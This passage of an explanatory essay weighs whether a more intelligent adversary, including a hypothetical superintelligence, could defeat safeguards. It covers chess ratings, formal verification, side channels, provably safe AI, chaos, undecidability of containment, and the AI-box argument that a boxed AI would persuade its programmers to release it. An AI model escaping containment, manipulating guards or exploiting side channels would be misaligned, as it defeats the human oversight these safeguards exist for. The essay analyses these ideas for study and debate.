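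Nobody has played a million such games to check. The formula chains together results between players who are closer in strength, and it assumes that the same rule holds at every level of strength. Elo originally assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve. For a gap of 200 points, his assumption also gives 76%, so results from ordinary tournaments hardly distinguish the two versions. For a gap of 2,449 points, however, the bell curve gives about one in 400 quadrillion. The ratings are also hard to compare, because an Elo rating measures strength only within the group of players who produced it, and programs mostly get theirs by playing other programs.

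titotal thought that his real chance was probably much lower than one in 1.3 million, about as likely as stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. But a bug could also make the chance higher. Calculated risks of disaster run into the same difficulty when the analysis behind them may be wrong. If there were even a one-in-100,000 chance that the program would crash and forfeit the game, that possibility would be 13 times as likely as the victory that the formula describes. None of this makes it sensible to bet on the amateur. The prediction that he will lose is very reliable, but the number attached to it is not.

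The winner is much harder to predict when the advantage in skill is small. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only about 58 rating points. Before the match, a spectator could have been almost certain that Deep Blue would beat a beginner, but had no basis for being as sure that it would beat Kasparov.

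### What makes the forecast reasonable

Several features of chess support the prediction that the stronger player will win. The rules are fixed and both players know them, so neither can win by inventing a new kind of move. The goal is also known, since each player in a serious game is trying to checkmate the other. Finally, in millions of recorded games, higher-rated players have usually beaten lower-rated ones. These records show that skill wins games in general, and how large an advantage a given player has.

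A burglary has fewer of these features. The burglar wants what is in the house, and insurers have records of past break-ins, but no rule book defines what a burglar may do. A good record can still support a forecast without a rule book, as Hobbs's record did for English tumbler locks.

People would have even less evidence for predicting whether a superintelligence could escape from an isolated computer. No such system has ever existed, so there are no past results from which to calculate a rating. Its success against other programs, or against human experts on written tests, would be indirect evidence, much as a chess rating is indirect evidence of how well a player would do at poker.

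The opponent's goal might also be unknown, but people may still be able to predict some of its behaviour. Arbital's contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that intelligent beings had built it to move energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. If many goals require energy, people may be surer of an agent's intermediate aims than of its final one. Similarly, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that one could use ordinary economic reasoning to predict some behaviour of competing superhuman agents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

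Chess also differs from a safeguard in a way that favors the argument. Nobody has solved the game, but most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Stockfish beats an amateur because the amateur makes mistakes, and a player rated 1100 makes plenty of them. Any weakness in a door is there before the burglar starts work, unless the people guarding it are part of the safeguard, in which case they can blunder just as chess players do. The two sides in chess also begin with equal forces, and a strong player who starts with too few pieces can lose to a weak one.

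### Options that nobody can list

Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't list all its options there in advance. The weak form of the idea covers options that people overlook but would recognise as effective if someone showed them. In chess, for example, a beginner may never think of giving up a queen to force checkmate three moves later, but will agree that it works after seeing the moves played out, since checking it requires only the rules.

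In the strong form, people would not recognise the strategy even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand a plan to run river water over the surfaces inside, but a drawing of an air conditioner, with no working model or explanation, would look like a pointless metal box. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets it lose heat to the air outside, and then lets it expand, which makes it cold enough to absorb heat from the room. To see why that would work, the medieval observer would have to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive a compressor, and they could not learn either fact by studying the drawing for longer.

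The distinction matters to anyone who relies on inspecting an agent's plans before it carries them out. This could work with a weakly uncontainable agent, because the inspector can recognise a dangerous plan even if they could not have thought of it. With a strongly uncontainable agent, the dangerous plan may look harmless or pointless. Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on what the observer knows. A cryptographer who had never heard of Kani's theorem could have looked at the main step of the attack on SIKE and seen no reason for it to work. The same cryptographer could follow the attack after reading an explanation, and the people who devised it were not superhuman.

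It is harder to say whether a superintelligence could use methods that we could never understand, even with an explanation, just as a chimpanzee could never understand an air conditioner. The physicist David Deutsch thinks it could not, because he holds that human minds are universal and can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. Even if he is right, explaining an attack to us might take much longer than carrying it out.

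Uncontainability also depends on the domain. Greater intelligence gives no advantage at tic-tac-toe, as long as the contest stays on the board, because the game is so small. The board has nine squares, so players can fill it in at most 362,880 orders, many of which are rotations or reflections of one another. A child who knows how to force a draw may be unable to guess which of several equally good moves a superintelligence will choose, but the choice makes no difference to the result.

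The disagreement is about how much of the world resembles tic-tac-toe. The arguments for strong uncontainability that Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital begin with the richness of some domains. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have already found surprising ways to exploit it, so there are probably others that nobody has found. Another argument is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although they had the same kind of brain. It would be strange if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

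However, some domains are very well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely and can derive them from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe, is also weak evidence that even the most powerful agents possible in our universe can't travel faster than light to new places. If undiscovered physics allowed this, some civilisation would probably have used it to reach us by now.

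These arguments are less opposed than they appear. The chemist's claim is convincing because it names a class of methods. Physicists have turned lead into gold in particle accelerators by changing the atoms' nuclei, which chemical reactions do not change. A medieval alchemist would have been wrong to say that nobody would ever turn lead into gold, but right to say that nobody would do it with the contents of his workshop. The Fermi paradox is evidence only against abilities whose effects would be visible across interstellar distances, so it has no bearing on whether someone can talk a guard into opening a door. The historical argument is biased because people remember the supposed impossibilities that turned out to be possible. They are less likely to notice the cases in which the experts were right, such as the centuries of failed attempts to build a perpetual-motion machine.

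### From unlisted options to winning ones

An adversary whose options nobody can list may still have no way to win. When only the two kings remain on a chessboard, a superhuman player has up to eight moves each turn, and a spectator can't predict which it will choose. But none of those moves can produce checkmate, because a king cannot attack the other king.

Surprising behaviour alone is not a sign of a winning plan, because a program can surprise people while being less competent than they are overall. Arbital's contributors think most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

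The missing premise is that at least some of the unlisted options work. Many unlikely options can together make success likely, just as repeated attempts can. If each option independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, ten of them give a chance of about 1%, but ten thousand make success almost certain. The appeal to rich domains uses this reasoning, which can be sound but relies on the options being independent. If they all fail for the same reason, as all of a lone king's moves fail to give checkmate in chess, adding a million more like them doesn't improve the chance of success.

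Evidence for the missing premise might be that similar safeguards have a record of failing, or that the adversary has many separate routes to its goal that share no obstacle. These are claims about the safeguard and its surroundings, and someone has to investigate them separately from how clever the adversary is.

In the formula P(win) = *h* × *f* × *w* × *m*, Vingean uncertainty is a reason to set *f* high, because a much smarter adversary will probably find a hole if there is one. It is little help in estimating *h*, the chance that a hole exists. An amateur chess player makes so many errors that *h* is close to 1, and Stockfish's skill decides the result. For a safeguard that has passed a good review, *h* may be far lower, and the adversary's chance of winning can't exceed *h*.

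### Coin tosses and new knowledge

Some readers have objected that predicting a result without predicting the steps isn't special. A fair coin has no intelligence or goals, and nobody can say how it will land on any one toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 heads.

The objection is right that a predictable total doesn't prove intelligence. Yampolskiy makes the same comparison in noting that people can predict ordinary physical processes without following every atom. But the two kinds of prediction work differently. The total for the coin follows by arithmetic from the probability of each toss. A person couldn't calculate the result against Deep Blue from the probabilities of its moves, since RandomBlue has the same move probabilities and loses.

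A thousand coin flips and a driver heading to the airport respond differently to interference. If someone secretly turns 200 of the coins to tails, the expected number of heads falls from 500 to 400, and the other coins don't make up the difference. A driver who finds a road closed takes another one, and the passenger still catches the flight. A capable adversary is harder to stop than a random fault because it can correct for obstacles like this, and an observer can test for that ability by introducing an obstacle.

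Deutsch's deeper objection builds on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper, which naimisha_forest summarises in *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we can't predict the growth of scientific knowledge, so we can't predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Vinge's principle has the same structure, with the stronger chess player in place of the future scientist.

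Deutsch extends the conclusion to probabilities. In a passage quoted on the blog Noah's Notes, he holds that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or even its probability, when the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect it. People in 1900 hadn't conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they didn't consider them unlikely. Deutsch calls attempts to foresee such things prophecy, to distinguish them from prediction. He also thinks they are biased towards bad outcomes, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, an account of one of his talks. On his view, if a superintelligence would defeat a safeguard by discovering something new, saying that it has a 90% chance of success is as much a prophecy as saying that it is bound to succeed.

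One reply is that Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery, and people can often predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. A novelist can be confident of finishing a book before deciding how it ends. People also behave as if probabilities apply to future knowledge. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 100 to 1 on a commercial fusion power station opening by 2030, and the same odds on none opening by then. Someone who believed that no probability was better than any other would have no reason to prefer either bet, but almost everyone would choose one without hesitation.

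People who share Deutsch's view answer that authors and chess programs work in familiar ways. We know a great deal about how authors work, and a chess program creates no new knowledge in Deutsch's sense, because it only searches for moves under rules its programmers gave it. On this view, the less we understand about how an agent produces its ideas, the less we are entitled to predict what it will achieve. This answer has some force if the adversary would need new science to win, but less if it could win by methods human attackers already use, such as guessing passwords or lying to a guard.

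Deutsch's argument also counts against an analyst who finds no hole. If nobody can assign a probability to what future knowledge will make possible, nobody can say that a hole is unlikely to be found. In 2011 no one could have said which piece of mathematics would break SIDH, but on his view it was also prophecy to promise that none ever would.

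## Can a mathematical proof or a physical limit stop a smarter opponent?

Mathematicians have proved that a few safeguards have no holes for anyone to find. The standard example is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender and receiver each hold a copy of the key, use it for one message and then destroy it.

Number the letters of the alphabet from 0 for A to 25 for Z. The sender adds the first letter of the key to the first letter of the message, and so on, returning to A after Z. With the key SGJ, the message YES becomes QKB. A spy who intercepts QKB can try all 17,576 three-letter keys and be none the wiser. The key DKD would turn QKB into NAY, and every other three-letter message also has exactly one key that would produce it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. If *M* is the message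 and *C* is the encrypted text, then

P(*M* | *C*) = P(*C* | *M*) × P(*M*) / P(*C*) = P(*M*).

The second step holds because a random key makes every encrypted text equally likely, whatever the message is, so P(*C* | *M*) = P(*C*). Intercepting the text therefore shouldn't change what the spy believes about the message. Greater intelligence can't help, because the text contains no information about the message except its length.

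The guarantee requires the key to be random, secret and new. If the sender uses one key for two messages, a spy can subtract one encrypted text from the other. This cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, from which a codebreaker can often recover both because ordinary language follows regular patterns. During the Second World War, Soviet manufacturers printed some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers later read parts of the messages encrypted with them. A spy can also steal the key or bribe the clerk who keeps it.

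Shannon proved that the message stays secret, but his proof doesn't rule out tampering. Someone who guesses that QKB stands for YES can turn it into the encrypted form of NAY without knowing the key, by adding the difference between the two words. The receiver then gets the wrong answer.

Borg (2016) explains in *The Laws (was the principles) of secure information systems design* that attackers can break into a perfectly secure design by "shifting system boundaries", for example by installing a program that records passwords as people type them. He knew of no mistake in an encrypted database he had written, but he still listed its weaknesses, such as what an observer could learn from the pattern of traffic. He thought designers should routinely state what they include in the system they call secure and defend that choice.

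### What the proofs leave out

Programmers can prove things about software too. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, which controls how programs use a computer's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof, with every step checked by a computer, that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The proof rules out entire types of bugs that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

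Klein and colleagues also published their assumptions. They assumed that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, worked correctly, as did the start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware. Other researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler by extending the proof to the translated program. The seL4 project still assumes correct hardware, and also assumes that any device able to write directly to memory is either trustworthy or under control. Its proofs don't cover what an attacker could learn from timing.

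Pedro Fonseca and colleagues investigated how often such assumptions fail in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate groups of computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of those tools could accept an unverified program if the proving program crashed.

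Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. The proofs had therefore worked, and a reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the small amount of code around those protocols. They built a tool to test that code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found elsewhere. But an adversary can also read the proofs' assumptions and concentrate on the same code.

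Some attacks don't require any bug in the software. They can use a side channel, which is a physical effect, such as timing or heat, that carries information or influence but was left out of the analysis. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how modern processors save time. A processor often guesses which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may have copied some data into the processor's fast memory, and the processor will fetch that data more quickly next time. An attacker who can provoke a wrong guess that involves a secret, and then measure how long later operations take, can work out the secret piece by piece. A proof that a program never outputs the secret can be correct and still fail to rule out this attack if its model of the processor leaves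 out timing.

Finding a side channel doesn't always take intelligence. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm made random changes to how transistors were wired together and kept the most successful variants. One circuit achieved a high score without generating any signal of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Nothing in the algorithm described a radio receiver. An engineer who studied only the wiring diagram would have seen no source for the signal.

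The algorithm could do this because it tested every variant on a physical board in a laboratory. If Bird and Layzell had run it on a simulator that left out radio waves, it could not have discovered a receiver. An adversary likewise needs some contact with the physical system to find an effect missing from everyone's models. A defender can make such discoveries less likely by limiting what the adversary can measure and how often it can try.

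### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped find the gap in the collider analysis, believes that engineers could use proofs to control even a superintelligence. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They propose that people, with help from AI, should specify precisely what a system must never do. An AI would then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. In one example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, but the machine that makes DNA won't operate without a proof of safety.

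The proposal relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can take an enormous search. Checking one is quick and simple, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that is only 300 lines long. People therefore wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the proof, or understand why its program works. This would partly address the problem of strategies that people can't recognise even when they see them, because an inspector who can't follow a plan could still reject it for lacking a proof.

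Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path that guarantees safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may find that way. The argument is reasonable for an exact description of a finite machine, but analysts know only whether they have found a proof, and the shortest one might be too long for anyone to write down. Analysts who have found neither a proof nor a hole therefore can't tell whether a hole exists.

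Critics mainly doubt that a proof about a formal description will hold in the real world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and even if they did, it would be very hard to collect data accurate enough to use with them. Dickson concludes that people should be "extremely skeptical" of claims that these methods will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses a related scheme that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. He says it only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time identifying the threats directly.

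Proving that a new molecule from the DNA machine is harmless would require an accurate model of what the molecule does in every human body, and nobody has one. Proving that the machine's software rejects every sequence not on an approved list is far easier. That proof would be useful, although an adversary could still try to get a dangerous sequence onto the list or build another machine.

Even a simple specification may allow what it was meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would let in a thief with a stolen password. They also recount that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the right code would not have protected against someone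 who guessed it.

Tegmark and Omohundro admit that many of the necessary components don't exist yet, and they list a formal framework for secure hardware as an unsolved problem. Progress on software has been faster. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write verified programs succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This progress addresses the complaint that proofs take too much labour, but not Dickson's objection, because a program can meet its specification perfectly even when the specification describes the world wrongly.

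### Problems that are hard for any mind

A limit that applies to every possible mind would constrain an adversary without a special safeguard. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that the laws of nature that constrain people will also constrain a superintelligence, and that even a better understanding of physics is very unlikely to overturn the known laws. Critics of the smarter-adversary argument often also cite limits from computer science and chaos theory.

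Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose you have 100 items and want to pack the most valuable selection that stays within your bag's weight limit. There are about 10³⁰ possible selections. This "knapsack" problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no method that always finds one quickly, and that a quick method for this problem would give quick methods for thousands of others. *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, argues that such results apply to any solver, however clever, and proposes confining AI systems behind hard problems, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

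Computational hardness is a good reason to dismiss some strategies. An adversary that has no better method than guessing will not find a 128-bit key. The key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need nearly 11 trillion years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe.

Pebblebed acknowledges that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack a fast solution, although nearly all experts believe it. Even with such a proof, a particular safeguard might be breakable, because a problem counts as hard if its worst cases are hard, and the safeguard might rely on an easy case. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the knapsack problem. To let the intended reader decrypt messages, they started with an easy knapsack and disguised it as a hard one. Within a few years Adi Shamir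 found a fast way to get around the disguise, though neither he nor anyone since has found a fast solution to the knapsack problem in general. The reviewers of SIKE also believed that it relied on a hard problem, until two mathematicians found a shortcut.

Practical problems often have structure that a good program can exploit. Tegmark and Omohundro mention software that is very good at finding values that make a long logical formula true, although this problem is also NP-complete. Adversaries also rarely need a perfect answer. A burglar, for example, can rob several houses without finding the shortest route between them. Complexity therefore rules out strategies that depend on solving the hard cases exactly, but an adversary might still steal the key, find an easy case or settle for an approximate answer.

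### Chaos and limited data

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits any intelligence that depends on prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. No instrument measures perfectly, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know the starting state, so detailed forecasts become useless after a certain time.

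Pinball is a simple example. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about the size of the bumpers themselves. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

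Heninger and Johnson think the human brain may amplify small uncertainties in a similar way. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict exactly how a person will respond, and would find it harder to control that person precisely over a long period. They present this as plausible but unproven, because individual neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions, and nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain.

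In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, several readers replied that an agent can steer a system it cannot predict. An expert pinball player watches the ball and tries to keep it where the flippers can reach it, without calculating twenty bounces in advance. A manipulator can likewise say something, observe the reaction and choose the next remark accordingly. One reader added that ordinary people already manipulate each other successfully. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the physical example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but can stay upright when vibrated rapidly.

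To steer a system, however, the agent has to stay in contact with it. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that if an AI had to keep intervening to influence someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. Another reply was that defenders who watch and correct a system themselves can cancel an intruder's small nudges, especially if they base some of their decisions on random numbers that the intruder can't influence. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on a long, exact chain of events with no chance of correction, such as making a single remark today so that a guard opens a door next month. It still allows short plans, plans that use feedback, and plans that rely on averages, such as a fraudster writing to ten thousand people without needing to know which of them will reply.

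*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made planning useless, humans could not plan either. A critic who appeals to chaos therefore has to show that people have already found nearly all the usable regularities in the world. Sotala makes the same point more cautiously in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, arguing that the limits to prediction are real but that nothing implies humans are close to them.

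Weather forecasting shows that people can misjudge such a limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate applied to a method that finds a past day resembling today and assumes that the weather will develop as it did then. The AI models are neural networks that learn general patterns of change instead, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

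Forecasters can gain accuracy by ignoring detail. Errors in weather forecasts tend to start in small, fast motions of the air and spread to larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Forecasts of large-scale weather stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. An adversary might similarly be able to predict what a crowd will do without being able to predict what any one person in it will do.

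Other results suggest that forecasts could reach much further. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions for hundreds of forecasts by another AI model, GraphCast. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days, about twice the traditional limit. But Vonich and Hakim found these starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, and nobody knows whether a forecaster could find them in advance. The same starting conditions reduced the error in Pangu-Weather by only 21% at best, so they were partly compensating for GraphCast's faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that AI weather models generally fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, which casts doubt on using them to measure how predictable the real atmosphere is.

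### Experiments that take time

Some facts can be learned only by waiting. A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, no matter who designs it. If an adversary's plan depends on such a fact and nobody has established it yet, thinking faster won't help the adversary learn it sooner.

A better experimenter may need fewer experiments. Suppose one of a thousand components is faulty. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests, but someone who can test groups, each time halving the number of components that could be faulty, needs only ten. An adversary with enough equipment could also run many experiments at once. But if each experiment lasts a month and depends on the result of the one before, ten of them still take ten months, and the defenders may notice the work in the meantime.

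This limit is most useful against plans that need new biology or new materials quickly. It is much weaker against plans that use published knowledge, as the attack on SIKE did, and it hardly affects attacks on software, because an attacker can test them thousands of times a second on a private copy.

### Is containment provably impossible?

Contrary to what Tegmark and Omohundro hope, some authors argue that mathematics shows a superintelligence cannot be contained. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this argument on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

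Alfonseca and colleagues prove that a perfect harm-checker can't exist. Such a checker could examine any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running the program would harm people. Suppose there were one. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful if *T* halts. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* halts, so the checker's result for it would reveal whether *T* halts. Since this would work for every *T*, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

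Turing's theorem is correct, but it applies to a checker that must judge every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. A program that only prints one word, for example, clearly stops. Alfonseca and colleagues list the "password checker problem", which asks whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input, as another undecidable problem. Yet a programmer can easily write a password checker that accepts exactly one input and prove that it does, because the programmer gets to choose the program.

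The busy beaver, another of their examples, has since made the difference clearer. It is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all halting programs of a given size for a very simple type of computer. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that mathematicians did not know whether the record-holding program with five internal states was a true busy beaver, because about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024 an international group of mostly amateur researchers produced a computer-checked proof that it is. The program stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable. But the answer for five states took decades, and no one knows how to analyse some six-state programs, so an analyst who can't choose the program may be unable to analyse even a small one.

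Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment in a very demanding way. A control system must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act in every other case. A cautious guard has an easier task because it may refuse whenever the answer is unclear. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would do this by rejecting every program without a valid proof, including many harmless ones. A cautious guard can also limit how long a program runs. Whether a program stops within a million steps is always decidable, since one can run it for that many steps and check.

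Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, noting that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and has been useful in applications such as train scheduling. But they think a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. That is a claim about usefulness, which the halting problem neither supports nor refutes. Engineers might also leave the intelligent program unrestricted and verify a simple barrier around it, proving, for example, that the barrier lets out no more than one yes-or-no answer a day. Such a proof would limit how much the program could communicate, but it would not show whether acting on the answers was wise.

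They also concede that people use billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that opening an application on a phone won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it is justified by the machine's abilities and possible motives, since undecidability applies equally to the programs on a phone. Undecidability would also limit the superintelligence, which could not solve the halting problem.

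Other impossibility results also depend heavily on their definitions. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) shows that, under strict definitions, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and as capable as humans all at once. A safe system is defined as one that never makes a false claim, and a system with general intelligence as one that always does at least as well as humans. The paper acknowledges that its result does not rule out a system that is all three in looser senses, which could still be useful in practice.

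Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and complains that researchers have tried to solve the control problem without first showing that a solution exists. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control anything simpler. But a proof that the worst case is uncontrollable wouldn't show that simpler systems are too. Yampolskiy agrees that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, because people can verify its code. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that technical progress will eventually force people to face the worst case. A ban or a decision to stop at simpler systems could prove that forecast wrong.

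Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or merely "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. But a critic's failure to imagine how anyone could control a superintelligence is weak evidence that nobody can, for the same reason that an analyst's failure to imagine an attack is weak evidence that none exists. Future engineers may know more than the critic does.

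Yampolskiy's strongest conclusion is that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. Few engineers would dispute this about bridges or aircraft, and they build them anyway. He answers that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when the possible harm is human extinction. If he means that a 1% risk of extinction is far too high, most people would agree. But he is plainly wrong if he means that reducing the risk from 50% to 1% achieves nothing, and a proof that the risk can never be exactly zero doesn't establish which of those risks people face.

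## How is the argument used in debates about superintelligence?

People who warn about superintelligence use the argument to answer critics who ask how exactly a machine would defeat humanity. They also use it to reject proposed safeguards in which nobody has shown a flaw, and to support a halt to AI development. Rejecting a safeguard as unproven only requires showing that a superintelligence might get past it, but forecasting that humanity will lose requires much more, including a reason to think that the machine would want to win.

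### "How exactly would it beat us?"

The best-known reply to this question is "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It relies on a distinction between easy and hard calls from the book's introduction, which Quirk quotes in the review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* It is an easy call that a lottery ticket will lose or that an ice cube will melt in hot water. Nobody can say which numbers the player will pick or which will come up, or trace the ice cube's molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a "very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so. Their best guess is that it would use strange technology that people did not know was possible, as the Aztecs did not expect guns.

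The comparison suggests more certainty than the evidence supports. We know how many combinations a lottery has, and people have watched many ice cubes melt, but nobody has ever seen a contest with a superintelligence. Quirk finds the chapter strong but complains that its physics examples suggest the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention an easy prediction that failed. When the flight attendant Vesna Vulović's airliner broke apart in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that she would die, but she survived.

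The chapter's central claim, that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity, is also narrower than the book's title. It concerns only ability, so it covers every factor in P(win) = *h* × *f* × *w* × *m* except *w*, the chance that the machine wants to win. The book argues in other chapters that the machine would want to. A reader can therefore accept chapter 6 and still doubt that everyone would die.

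Chapters 7 to 9 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tell a story in which an AI becomes superintelligent and kills everyone. They offer it as an example of how things might go, not as a prediction. A detailed story is nearly always improbable. If it has ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the whole story has less than one chance in a thousand, even if the machine could have succeeded equally well with different details. So a critic who finds one step implausible hasn't refuted the general claim. By the same reasoning, a vivid story shouldn't make a reader much more worried. It can show at most that one route is coherent, and its defenders lose that example if somebody proves that a step is impossible. If they keep answering that the machine would find some other route, they invite the charge made in the title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable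 stories of doom*.

There are reasons to expect warnings about superintelligence to lack detail whether or not the danger is real. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that any route to ruin that people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. A convincing recipe for destroying the world would also be dangerous in itself. Nielsen sympathises with an investor who complained that pessimists never explain convincingly how things will go wrong, but thinks that everyone should be glad of the vagueness. He adds that these obstacles to giving details would exist even if the worry were "total baloney", so the lack of detail is not evidence for or against the danger.

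Nielsen first asks whether any "recipe for ruin" exists, such as a world-destroying device that a bright teenager could build in a month for $10,000. He then asks, as a separate question, whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe. These questions correspond to *h* and *f*, respectively.

One of Nielsen's examples comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice called Ice-9 stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Some people argue that if such a crystal were possible, it would have formed by accident in the oceans long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because even if Ice-9 is unlikely to form by chance, a designer could aim for a molecular arrangement too complicated to arise that way.

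Nielsen does not claim to know that a recipe for ruin exists. Quite a few of the scientists he asked found the idea plausible, but others did not. Whether one exists depends on physics and existing technology, not on how clever a superintelligence is.

### The AI-box games

A short dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2002 is the clearest example of rejecting a safeguard without showing a flaw in it. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its original programmers. The other replies that an AI that thinks faster and better than a person would persuade them to release it, because "humans are not secure". Neither speaker can say what words would persuade the programmers, but the second thinks the first speaker's failure to imagine such words is no protection.

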